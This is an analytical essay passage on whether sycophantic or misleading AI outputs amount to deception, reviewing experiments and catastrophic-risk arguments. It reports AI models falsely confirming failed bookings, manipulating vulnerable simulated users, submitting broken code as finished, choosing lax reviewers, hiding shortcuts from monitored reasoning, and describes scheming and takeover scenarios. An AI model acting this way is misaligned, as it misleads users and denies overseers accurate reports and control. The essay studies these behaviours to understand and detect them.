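Researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Training made people approve of the output more often but barely made it more correct.

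| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless. But the trained model's programs were more tangled, so people relied on tests instead of reading the code, and wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. This closely resembles the spreadsheet with the tidy first pages. The trained question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing.

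Wen and colleagues call this "unintended" sophistry, but they mean that the developers didn't intend it. The name leaves open whether the models did.

A later check of their code weakens the question-answering result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models weren't given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. In 86–88% of cases, the model being trained was given an extract too short to work out the answer from. When they reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, full passages and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward without becoming more accurate. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, in which roughly a third of the problems had also been cut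 short.

In a reply in the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend withholding the passage from the reward model, arguing that people with little time can't check long texts either. That is a reasonable defence of using a badly informed judge. Asking a model about a story it has mostly not seen is harder to defend. They answer that many companies also have to shorten texts, but that doesn't make the setup typical of leading developers.

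The flaw also affects what kind of deception this could have been. A model that has seen only a tenth of a story usually doesn't know the correct answer, so it fails the traditional requirement that a deceiver disbelieve what it argues for. It could still meet Carson's weaker condition if it intended to convince anyone. The case for functional deception is, if anything, stronger, because a persuasive argument was almost the only way to earn a reward.

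A probe had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own models, it did little better than chance. You would expect this if nothing inside the models marked their output as wrong, though a probe can fail for other reasons.

### When the model has the facts

An experiment in a simulated shop gives better evidence about what a model knows when it misleads people. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave an assistant a list of product features, while the customer saw only prices. The customer asked for a particular feature, and the researchers controlled whether the list showed that the cheapest product had it. They compared a version of Llama-3-8B before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

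| What the assistant's list shows | Claims the product has the feature, before | Claims the product has the feature, after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it, or has a poor version | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained model still claimed the feature less often when the product lacked it, so it hadn't become completely indifferent to the truth. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions, and they conclude that training mainly made it less committed to reporting what it knew, rather than confusing it about the products. If so, its false claims about missing features meet the traditional disbelief condition. Its claims about features that weren't on the list meet only Carson's version of that condition.

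Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks for help booking something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The user tends to give a thumbs-down if the assistant mentions the error. Llama-3-8B learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to act as if it hadn't tried to make the booking, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

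The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This could stop the lies about successful bookings, but the assistant instead learned to discourage people from booking, which was harder to detect.

The false booking confirmation has the same structure as the unfinished spreadsheet. The user approves because he believes he has a ticket, and he believes it because he can't see that the booking failed. It is hard to attribute the false confirmation to ignorance, since the error message is in the text the assistant has just received. But this doesn't show that the assistant tells users they have tickets because it represents what they will believe. Training may simply have taught it to write a confirmation whenever a booking attempt ends.

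### Strategy or a conditioned response?

Williams and colleagues found more sophisticated behaviour in a therapy chatbot that users talk to about problems such as the temptation to take drugs. Some of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. A short description of each user implied either that he was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or that he made his own decisions.

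Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before this training.

On the strategic reading, the model works out which users are easily led and what they will reward, then chooses its words accordingly. Some of the reasoning it wrote before answering supports this. When Williams and colleagues gave it two versions of the same user, one with gullible traits and one without, it often planned to manipulate the gullible one, almost always claiming this was for the user's own good. But the model had never written out its reasoning during training, and such reasoning may not reflect what produces an answer, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent.

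On the other reading, the model has learned to respond differently to two kinds of description. A dog can similarly learn to beg only from the guest who feeds it, without understanding why that guest gives in. Williams and colleagues compare their result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. They also found that the effect persisted when the descriptions no longer said that gameable users were gullible. This fits conditioning well, because it suggests the model could use any reliable cue and didn't need the idea of gullibility.

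*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) shows how much the cues matter. It reports on 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained in three similar settings where half the users were gameable. It measures how much more harmfully each model behaved towards gameable users than towards the others. This gap was smaller for larger models in the therapy setting (a correlation of −0.84 with size), but larger for them when users asked a general chatbot about trying something harmful for the first time (+0.81) and when users asked about politics (+0.72).

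Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the advice setting step by step to make it more like therapy. Telling the models that they were therapists was enough to remove the tendency for larger models to behave worse. The pattern came close to the one in the therapy setting only when the researchers also described users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style, such as how much a message seemed to seek validation.

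Both readings can explain some of this. Larger models seem better at noticing faint signs of what a user wants to hear, and a model acting strategically would need that skill. But a model that pursued approval by any means would have little reason to spare vulnerable people because it was labeled a therapist, so the label's effect looks more like a habit tied to a cue. The comparison is imperfect because the therapist label also appeared in the simulated user's instructions, which may have changed what users rewarded.

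Conditioning is enough to explain the published results for these small models, so I count the selective behaviour as weak evidence of strategy. To meet Thormann's criterion, a model must go further and adapt flexibly to what each person is ready to believe. A booking assistant would come closer if it stopped lying the first time it learned that a user could see the error messages.

The therapy result also doesn't show selective deception of the kind in the spreadsheet case. Gameable users rewarded encouragement because they wanted it, whether or not it gave them a false belief. In the booking setting, users did approve because they believed something false, but all of them were gameable, so the model had no other users to treat differently.

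Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits flaws in reward models and hides this aim. They trained the concealment deliberately, so the model is useful for testing detection methods but isn't evidence of whether ordinary training on approval would also produce concealment.

### The verdict on the spreadsheet

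The verdicts on the spreadsheet assume that training favoured tidy first pages because checkers took them as a sample of the whole.

| Definition | The robot hand | The unfinished spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Not deception | Unproven |
| Carson | Not deception | Unproven, but a model with no view of the later pages could qualify |
| Apollo Research; Smith and colleagues | Not deception | Unproven |
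| Thormann | Not deception | Unproven; the model must represent what the checker will believe |
| Kenton and colleagues | Deception | Deception |
| Park and colleagues | Deception | Deception |
| Chen, Fang and colleagues | Doubtful | Deception if the model registers that the later pages are bad |
| Dung | Deception, if winning approval counts as its goal | Deception, with the same proviso |
| Artiga and Paternotte | Deception | Deception |
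| Tarsney | Deception, if a video clip counts as a statement | Deception, if handing over the file implies that the work is done |
| Causal, within a conversation | Not deception | Untested |
| Causal, across training | Deception | Deception |

Shaping output to look right to the checker is clearly deception under more definitions than agreement or flattery is, mainly because neither a shared opinion nor the pleasure of a compliment can explain her approval. She wouldn't be pleased to learn that most of a spreadsheet is a mess, so her approval depends on her not knowing.

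That answers the question that Artiga and Paternotte's definition left open for the essay, and it also settles how the causal definition applies to training. If checkers had believed every file was clean whatever its first pages looked like, tidying those pages would have earned no extra approval. Because the approval depends on the belief, it no longer matters whether the definition requires the sender to intend the checker's decision or her false belief.

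The falsehood is also easier to establish than with the political opinion or the essay, because anyone can open the spreadsheet at page 40. The checker had no mistaken view of the file before she saw the output, so the output plainly caused her false belief.

None of this settles whether the intentional definitions apply, because they require evidence about the model itself. A schoolboy whose teacher marks only the first page of his homework may learn to take more care over first pages. He might be counting on her not to read the rest, or he might never have thought about why the later pages don't seem to matter.

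## What evidence could show whether a tailored answer was meant to mislead?

Suppose a model calls a student's weak essay strong. To conclude that it meant to mislead her, you would need evidence that:

1. It represents the essay as weak. (On Carson's version, it only has to lack the belief that the essay is strong.)
2. It represents what its praise will lead her to believe.
3. It praises the essay because of that expected effect.

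A model that sincerely overrates its users' work fails the first condition. A model that expects a user to believe its praise, but would have written the same praise without that expectation, fails the third. Most experiments on sycophancy provide evidence only about the first condition. To test the others, researchers can change the situation and see whether the answer changes, measure the model's internal activity, or read the reasoning it writes before answering.

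### Changing the situation

If a model flatters people to win approval, it has no reason to flatter someone whose approval is guaranteed. (This is the idea behind behavioural intention.) But a student may approve of a compliment she doesn't believe, so this test can't show that the model wanted to mislead her. You could also tell the model that a teacher has already shown her exactly what is wrong with the essay. Praise might still please her, but it could hardly fool her. The two tests together separate three explanations:

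| Why the model praises the essay | If approval is guaranteed | If the student knows the essay is weak |
|---|---|---|
| To win approval by making her believe the praise | It stops | It stops |
| To win approval by pleasing her | It stops | It continues |
| Out of habit | It continues | It continues |

Questions of fact need a different version of the test. If you tell a model that the user knows the capital of Australia, and the user then says it is Sydney, the model has more reason to accept that answer. It is safer to tell the model that a separate grader knows the answer.

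The experiments closest to these concern work that only looks finished, like the half-tidied spreadsheet. The forum post *why do models task game* is about coding agents, models that carry out software tasks by running commands. In one task, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a chart load faster without changing how it looked. The automatic check on speed and appearance was temporarily off, and the model had that information. In one run it met the speed target by spoiling the chart's appearance, then submitted the work as finished.

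The researchers restarted this run many times from just before the decision. When they added a notice that the check was on again, the model stopped submitting bad work as finished, which a fixed habit of declaring work finished wouldn't explain. A notice that the check was still off had little effect, so the model wasn't just responding to a reminder that checks exist. But the behaviour occurred in only 2 of 77 runs, and the researchers don't estimate how much other corner-cutting has the same cause.

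In another run the timing tool gave erratic readings, and DeepSeek reasoned its way to the conclusion that the chart was probably fast enough. This time the notice didn't deter it from submitting the work, which it did in 55 of 57 restarts with the notice and 73 of 96 without it. A check gives a model no reason to hold back work it judges to be good. The same model doing the same task can therefore seem to be avoiding detection in one run and deceiving itself in another, so a verdict on one run may not apply to the next.

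A model can also avoid a check without wanting anyone to have a false belief. An automatic check has no beliefs, and a model might avoid it simply because it is an obstacle. The results for another model, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to explain that way. Researchers let it choose between a reviewer who would read one trivial file and a reviewer who would also run its work. After cutting corners on a task, it almost always chose the less thorough reviewer, but after doing the work properly, it always chose the more thorough one.

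GPT-OSS's choice depended on the quality of its work and on what the reviewer would discover, which is good evidence for the first two conditions. But the researchers had asked it to think carefully about reviewers, so it may not have been thinking about them when it cut corners.

Changing the prompt can also greatly change a model's answers without revealing any intent. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) asked Llama-3-8B about both sides of 25 questions, such as whether cats are better than dogs. The prompt told the model to reply as a friend in a casual conversation, and the user began with "I think". On seven topics the model usually agreed with whichever side the user took, 93% of the time on average. With a neutral prompt it agreed 5% of the time, and with a prompt that cast it as an expert, it agreed 2% of the time.

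Buchan attributes the difference to the friendly setting. That may be right, but the neutral prompt also left out "I think", and the expert prompt presented the opinion as something "a user claims". The model may have stopped agreeing partly because nobody in the conversation held the opinion any more. Also, a model playing a friend who loves cats isn't necessarily trying to mislead anyone about cats.

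Testing a model on both sides of a question helps establish what it believes. Llama agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, which looks sycophantic, but it usually rejected the opposite claim, so it seems to have a stable preference for books. A model that agrees with both sides probably has no settled opinion, which is evidence that it meets Carson's condition rather than the traditional one.

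Models may also detect that they are in an experiment. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from the honesty test MASK and asked what job their writer probably had. It very often gave "AI researcher" or "AI safety researcher" as the answer, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. A sentence promising to approve of any answer might also lead a model to classify a prompt as part of an experiment.

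### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe could in principle test the first two conditions without asking the model anything. Earlier studies of models that agree with users found that a model's internal activity can be used to distinguish false claims from true ones, but their results conflicted on whether that activity still represents the right answer when the model agrees with a mistaken user. The third condition is harder to test because it concerns what causes the answer.

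Buchan changed Llama's behaviour with a common method called activation steering. He took the average difference between the model's internal activity before it disagreed and before it agreed, then added that difference while the model was answering. Agreement fell by 89% on the topics where Llama had agreed with both sides, and by 14% on plain facts, such as that the Earth is round. Before steering, it had agreed with both kinds of statement about equally often (93% and 96%).

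The steering therefore reduced agreement in general, though it reduced sycophantic agreement much more. Most evaluations would not detect this because they test only the mistaken side of a factual question. Llama almost never agreed that the Earth was flat to begin with, so steering could not make that answer worse.

Buchan found that the two kinds of agreement had different patterns of activity inside the model, with a similarity of 0.15–0.20, where 1 would mean identical. Yet the direction he used to steer the model overlapped with both about equally. He concludes that researchers may be able to detect a distinction in a model's activity without being able to use it to control the model.

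This matters for evidence about intent because a probe that separates flattery from sincere praise might detect something that accompanies flattery without causing it. Similarly, a nurse's pulse might rise whenever she tells a patient a comforting lie. You could use her pulse to detect the lies, but it doesn't make her tell them. Buchan mainly studied one small model, and more precise interventions, for example on individual attention heads, might work better.

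An experiment by Yang and colleagues, which Thormann describes, comes closer to identifying a cause. They told language models to answer honestly or lie about true and false statements. In models capable of lying, the instruction to lie reversed the usual pattern in the last layers, so that true statements looked like false ones and vice versa. When the researchers replaced this activity with activity from honest answers, the models answered honestly. So the models seem to have separate states for whether a statement is true and whether to lie about it. But the models lied because the researchers told them to, which doesn't require any idea of what a listener will believe.

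To look for that missing idea, Thormann suggests training a probe to recognise when a model represents another agent as acquiring a true or a false belief. Researchers would then check whether the same representation is active as the model finishes its own deceptive answer. If disrupting it made the model worse at deceiving people, this would suggest the representation helps produce the deception.

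To apply this to the essay, you would also need to compare deceptive praise with honest feedback. A good teacher thinks about what her student will believe too, so a representation of the student's beliefs isn't evidence of deception by itself. If the model praises the weak essay less once researchers remove its expectation that the student will be misled, that would be evidence that it meant to mislead her. If it praises the essay just as much, her false belief is at most a side effect.

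### Why a lie detector misses misleading truths

Most probes for deception look for statements that the model represents as false, which is a simpler target. Smith and colleagues see some advantages in this, since known falsehoods are easier to produce in the laboratory than strategic deception, and a model that deceives people will often need to say false things. But you can deceive someone without saying anything false, as Mary did when she told John about Valentino's mononucleosis. Thormann cites a 2026 paper by Berger for the objection that lie detectors reduce deception to lying and so miss these cases.

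Suppose the model that tidied only the start of the spreadsheet writes, "I've removed the duplicates from the first page." This is true, and the model represents it as true, but the user wrongly infers that the other pages are clean too. A lie detector compares the model's statement with what the model represents as true, so it would find no mismatch. A more accurate detector wouldn't help, because the only false claim is the one the user inferred.

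Smith and colleagues suggest asking the model follow-up questions and applying the lie detector to its replies. If you asked whether page 40 was clean, the model would have to admit the problem, lie or avoid the question. This could work well if another program asked hundreds of questions. It is less useful to the person who receives the file, since anyone who thought of asking about page 40 could look at it.

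Standard lie-detection methods also often fail on types of lie they weren't trained on, particularly when nothing in the transcript gives the lie away, according to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026). The paper says that older tests, including those for sycophancy, often confuse ignorance with deception. A detector trained on such data could learn to recognise when a model doesn't know the answer rather than when it is lying.

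Misleading answers also need not share an internal feature that could be detected. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves away to reveal a threat from another. The program may find each move by searching through possible continuations, without any component that represents discovered attacks. Similarly, a model might systematically mislead people without any internal feature that marks its answers as misleading. Smith and colleagues expect simpler forms of deception, in particular, to have separate mechanisms.

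### Reading what the model writes before it answers

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it will hide a mistake from the user and then does so, few people would call this an accident. After GPT-OSS cut corners on one coding task, researchers asked it whether the work was complete and correct. In 92% of cases its reasoning acknowledged that it wasn't, but its replies admitted this in only 33%, so it often told the user something its own reasoning contradicted.

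Conclusions are harder to draw when the reasoning contains no such plan. *why do models task game* documents misleading final reports by 20 models across five tasks. Some reports contained invented measurements, yet the reasoning before them was often as brief as "Let me summarize what I've done." The researchers suggest that these models may have learned a habit of writing impressive reports because reward models favoured them, but say it is unclear how much of the behaviour is habit and how much is deceptive intent.

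Smith and colleagues note that current models struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing them down, so a model that kept up an elaborate deception for weeks would probably leave traces in its written reasoning. Calling an essay strong takes one sentence and hardly any planning, so in that case a lack of incriminating reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model did not mean to mislead.

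Training can also remove the evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small run, not part of any released model, in which the training process had access to a model's written reasoning and so put pressure on it. Google measured how often the model took shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, and how often it mentioned them.

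During the run, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the rate at which the model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the pressure on its reasoning caused the change.

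If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

The model may not have learned to hide its shortcuts, because a model can learn to avoid certain words without representing that anyone reads them. The model that assessed loan applications may have learned its critical language in the same way. If raters scored a chatbot's reasoning and preferred reasoning that sounded sincere, that reasoning would become tailored to raters too.

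### Why the evidence may not settle what a model intended

Smith and colleagues think all these methods have the same problem. To test a detector, you need examples you already know to be strategic deception and others you know to be honest. But to label an example as strategic deception, you have to know what the model believed and was trying to do, which is what you wanted to use the detector to find out.

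They adopt Dennett's interpretationist view of belief. On this view, you can often work out an agent's beliefs from its desires and actions, or any one of the three from the other two. You can usually guess an animal's desires, because most animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate. If a hungry dog goes to the kitchen, you can infer that it believes there is food there.

With a chatbot you see only what it writes, and several combinations of belief and desire could explain it:

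| What the model believes about the essay | What it wants | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| It is weak | The student's approval | "This is a strong essay." |
| It is weak | To encourage her to keep writing | "This is a strong essay." |
| It is strong | To give an accurate opinion | "This is a strong essay." |

Smith and colleagues argue against assuming that a model wants whatever training rewarded. They compare this to saying that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. Natural selection favoured animals that reproduced successfully, but those animals don't think about their genes.

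You might also test how the model behaves in other situations, as you would with a person. But a new prompt may change the beliefs or desires you were trying to measure. This may have happened when GPT-4 refused to translate the instructions for explosives.

A model in conversation also takes few actions that we can compare with its words. A man who says his house is safe and then moves his family out shows that he doesn't believe what he said. But if a chatbot calls an essay strong in one conversation and weak in another, we have no obvious reason to treat either statement as its real opinion.

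Training a model to hold a particular belief and then lie about it doesn't solve the problem, because you would first have to check that it had acquired the belief, using the same doubtful methods. If you then trained it never to reveal the belief, you could no longer check by asking.

Smith and colleagues also think that in some cases there may be no fact about what a model believes or wants, rather than a fact that is hard to discover. Someone who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, several descriptions of a model's beliefs and goals might predict its behaviour equally well, and there may be no further fact about which is correct.

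A representationalist could dispute that last step. If beliefs are internal states, the model may have a definite belief even when its behaviour fits several. But researchers would still need a reliable way to detect that belief, and they can't check whether a probe is reliable without examples where they already know what the model believes.

The argument is most persuasive for chatbots that only talk. Smith and colleagues themselves recommend studying agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. GPT-OSS's choice of reviewer is evidence of this kind, since the model acted as though its work was bad while telling users the work was good. Smith and colleagues also don't think the problem is hopeless, because biologists have identified strategic deception in some intelligent animals.

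### Conditioned deception and sycophancy

Until better evidence is available, many examples of tailored output probably count as what Smith and colleagues call conditioned deception, in which the deceiver responds to a cue rather than to an inference about someone's state of mind. For example, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model misleads Alice, but it probably isn't trying to make her believe anything in particular.

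Smith and colleagues don't separate instincts from learned habits in AI, because a language model's training doesn't clearly divide into a stage like evolution and a stage like an individual's lifetime.

They say that when training leads a model to produce output that convinces an automated rater, this is probably a "lower level reflexive" form of deception. They don't say whether sycophancy is conditioned deception, but the same reasoning applies to most flattery and agreement that models learn from human raters, unless a model shows the flexibility that Thormann requires of strategic deception.

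That makes conditioned deception a sensible default for sycophancy, but flexibility is a matter of degree. A dog that whines to get into the garden might learn to stop whenever its owner frowns. It would then pass the test of responding to a sceptical owner, although it had only learned a second cue. To rule this out, you would need to test the dog in a situation unlike any it had met before. Such a situation is especially hard to find for a language model, because its training text contains many stories about people who flatter, lie and get caught.

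### Measuring the effects on people instead

Supporters of functional definitions can reply that we can decide whether a model deceives people without answering these questions, by finding out whether its answers give people false beliefs and whether those beliefs benefit the model or explain why training favoured the answers. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it might be more fruitful to set aside mental states and study only behaviour, for example by detecting false statements regardless of what the model believes, though they wouldn't strictly call the result a deception detector.

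A functional verdict still requires evidence, much of it from people. To find out whether praise misleads students, researchers have to ask them what they think of their essays and compare those who received praise with those who didn't. To find out whether training favoured the praise because it misled raters, researchers also have to ask whether the raters believed it.

Small effects need large experiments. Suppose that undeserved praise raises the proportion of students who think their weak essay is good from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, you would need about

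$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50+0.55\times0.45)}{(0.55-0.50)^2}\approx 1{,}560$$

students in each group, or more than 3,100 altogether. That would cover one model and one kind of praise. Researchers can restart a coding agent hundreds of times from the same point, but they can't make a student forget the first reply and read another. Tarsney's fuller test, which compares people's beliefs with what they would endorse after studying the evidence at length, would take far longer.

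Models can change faster than researchers can complete such studies. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. Using AI models to simulate readers or spot misleading answers would be much quicker. But if developers also trained a chatbot on those models' judgements, the models would become its raters, and the chatbot could learn to give answers that satisfied them but still misled people.

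## Which arguments for catastrophic risk need the deception to be intended?

A student misled by a chatbot about her essay ends up with the same false belief whether or not the chatbot intended it. Intent matters more to people who fear that AI could one day cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They have two main arguments in which AI systems mislead people, and only one requires the systems to intend it.

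### Two arguments

The scheming argument has these steps:

1. Training produces an AI system with a goal that its developers didn't intend.
2. The system understands that they would retrain it or shut it down if they found out.
3. It therefore misleads them about its goal, so that it can pursue the goal later.
4. They don't see through this, and they give the system more power.
5. Once they can no longer stop it, it pursues its goal openly, with catastrophic results.

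The selection argument has different ones:

1. Developers train AI systems on what people approve of, and customers keep the systems whose results look best.
2. As AI takes on work that people can't check, the results that look best are less often the ones that are best.
3. Training and competition therefore increasingly favour systems that mislead people.
4. People depend on the same systems to tell them what is going wrong.
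5. They lose the ability to notice serious problems and correct them, with catastrophic results.

Both arguments appear in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped to develop training on human feedback. He begins with selection. You can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many tactics and keeping the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because you can't quickly measure whether you have succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Police forces, for example, could end up reducing complaints by suppressing them and giving people a false sense of security.

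Christiano calls the result "manipulation and deception", but it doesn't depend on what any system intends. A made-up calculation shows why. Suppose an AI system has failed at a task. If it reports the failure, it earns nothing. If its report hides the failure, it earns 1 when the rater misses this and loses $c$ when the rater notices. If raters notice a proportion $d$ of hidden failures, hiding one earns $(1-d) - cd$ on average, which is better than nothing whenever

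$$d < \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

If the penalty for being caught hiding a failure is four times the reward for hiding one undetected, training favours hiding failures when raters notice fewer than 20% of them. If the penalty is 99 times the reward, the threshold falls to 1%. Large penalties therefore help a lot, but only while raters can still notice some of the failures. The calculation doesn't depend on the system's beliefs or goals.

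Christiano then turns to systems that seek influence. Such a system has a reason to do well in training, because good performance gets it deployed. If developers give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way for such a system to gain power. He doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which makes such systems more likely. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to pretend. On balance, he finds it "very plausible" that influence-seeking would appear by default.

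The scheming argument needs the deception to be intended, because the intention explains why a system that behaves well now would behave badly later. A schemer is helpful only to avoid correction, so it has a reason to stop when its overseers lose control, whereas a system with a mere habit of seeming helpful has no particular reason to stop.

### Sycophants and schemers

In a 2021 guest post, Cotra compares AI developers to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are Saints, who want to help. Others are Sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, or Schemers, who want the company for themselves. All three can do well in an interview that the child designs.

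Her example of a Schemer is a model that designs drugs. Early in training, learning more chemistry and physics nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model comes to want that knowledge for its own sake. Later it works out that its developers want drugs and would use further training to change its motives. It wants to run huge particle colliders one day, so it acts like a Saint until nobody can stop it.

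Cotra's Sycophants can be just as dangerous. A financial adviser that pursues approval might put customers' money into Ponzi schemes that appear to pay well. A biotechnology model might secretly release pathogens so that it can quickly produce the cure. These systems are very different from a chatbot that calls Sydney the capital of Australia because a user said so. The biotechnology model has to plan the release and keep people from finding out. A Sycophant like this deceives people intentionally, even though its only goal is their approval.

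A model that flatters people may do so out of habit, because it wants approval, or because approval helps it get something else. Research on scheming is mostly about models with the third motive, called Schemers, and they are the primary concern of *How likely is deceptive alignment?*

A model that only wants approval might still try to take over, as Cotra argues in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a powerful model, Alex, on human feedback. Alex understands its training and its raters' biases, so it learns to appear safe and honest while deceiving the raters whenever this earns more reward. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". While Magma is in control, Alex mostly does what people want. Once many copies of Alex are running large parts of the economy, Alex could get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by pleasing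 people.

Cotra assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that training on human feedback can produce models this powerful, and that companies take only basic precautions. She doesn't claim that all of this will happen.

She also says that telling raters white lies "wouldn't necessarily rise to the level of an existential threat". Students and employees do much the same to their teachers and employers. She worries about the strategy behind the lies, because it could lead to much worse behaviour when the stakes are higher. On this view, everyday flattery matters mainly as evidence of what kind of system produces it.

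In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano describes a catastrophe in which no system has a hidden goal and all of them keep trying to make things look good to people. The first scandals are minor. A financial adviser buys into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. People respond by penalizing fraud that comes to light later and by adding cameras and audits, which works for years. But AI systems design and build the new cameras too, and eventually nobody can tell whether a factory is making household goods or weapons without asking another AI. In the end, machines seize the data centres, feed themselves "images of optimal news forever", and stop or kill anyone who interferes.

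Christiano presents this as a worse outcome than he expects. It also shows that the selection argument can involve intention again at a late stage, because machines that destroy cameras so that no bad news gets through seem to be acting on a plan. The slow decline in his 2019 essay doesn't require a plan, since people could lose control of events through systems that had only learned which reports people like.

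### What sycophancy is evidence for

Sycophancy is fairly direct evidence that training on approval can favour misleading answers. Some reward models prefer replies that agree with a user's mistake, and Liang and colleagues' shop assistant learned to claim features that products lacked. The selection argument also claims that the problem gets worse as the work gets harder to check, but people could have checked those answers with a little effort.

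*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes what this can look like. It is mainly about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and draws on its author's experience of giving them long, difficult tasks. Opus 4.5 often stopped before it had finished, then said it was done and gave a long list of achievements, sometimes with a column of check marks. It tended to skip the parts that were hardest to get right and hardest to check. Yet when the author asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't.

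Other AI models didn't reliably catch this when they reviewed the work. They sometimes believed misleading write-ups, and they could judge runs that cheated to be better even when those runs achieved less. The author's overall impression was that AI was getting better at making its work seem good faster than at making it good. The selection argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence here is one person's impression, based on tasks that push models to their limits. The author also gave a 70% chance that these particular problems would be much less serious within a year, but expected similar ones to persist wherever work is very hard to check.

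There is less evidence that people will lose the ability to correct such problems. OpenAI noticed within days that its GPT-4o update was too flattering and withdrew it. Christiano expects people to fix problems like this for a while, until the fixes become too complicated to understand. That makes his argument hard to test, because successful corrections now don't rule out failure later.

At most, sycophancy supports the scheming argument by showing that training can instil tendencies that developers didn't want. A tendency to agree needn't be a goal, and if it is one, the goal may only be to please the person in the conversation. The experiments on sycophancy also provide no evidence that models flatter people to avoid retraining.

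### One word for both

People can easily miss this difference if they call everything "deception". A brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, also titled *AI Deception*, lists forms that deception by an AI can take, including flattering users it knows are wrong, hiding its true capabilities and appearing aligned during evaluation. The brief reports that researchers have already observed such behaviours and warns that AI deception can result in loss of control. Each of these statements may be true, but they don't establish that flattery is an early form of the behaviour that leads to loss of control, as a reader could easily conclude.

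Readers could make the same mistake with the introduction to Chen, Fang and colleagues' survey *AI Deception*, which describes AI deception as a speculative concern that has become "an empirically demonstrated risk". That is correct on a functional definition, but the speculative concern was largely about AI systems that deliberately hide their goals, and examples of flattery don't demonstrate that.

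If a model flatters people out of habit, that is a reason to doubt that it is scheming. Concluding that there is nothing to worry about would be the reverse of the earlier mistake, because such a habit is what training will produce if the selection argument is right.

Some of the evidence for scheming may rely too much on words like "deceive" and "understand". Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers reported feats such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then Herb Terrace, who had hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim, would become an interpreter, recorded and analysed all of Nim's signing. He found that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange, and that the trainers had been giving cues without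 realising it.

Terrace suggested that the apes had simply learned to keep signing until a treat arrived. Summerfield and colleagues note that this closely resembles reward hacking, where an AI system finds an unintended way to score well. It also resembles conditioned sycophancy, where a model learns to produce whatever earned approval.

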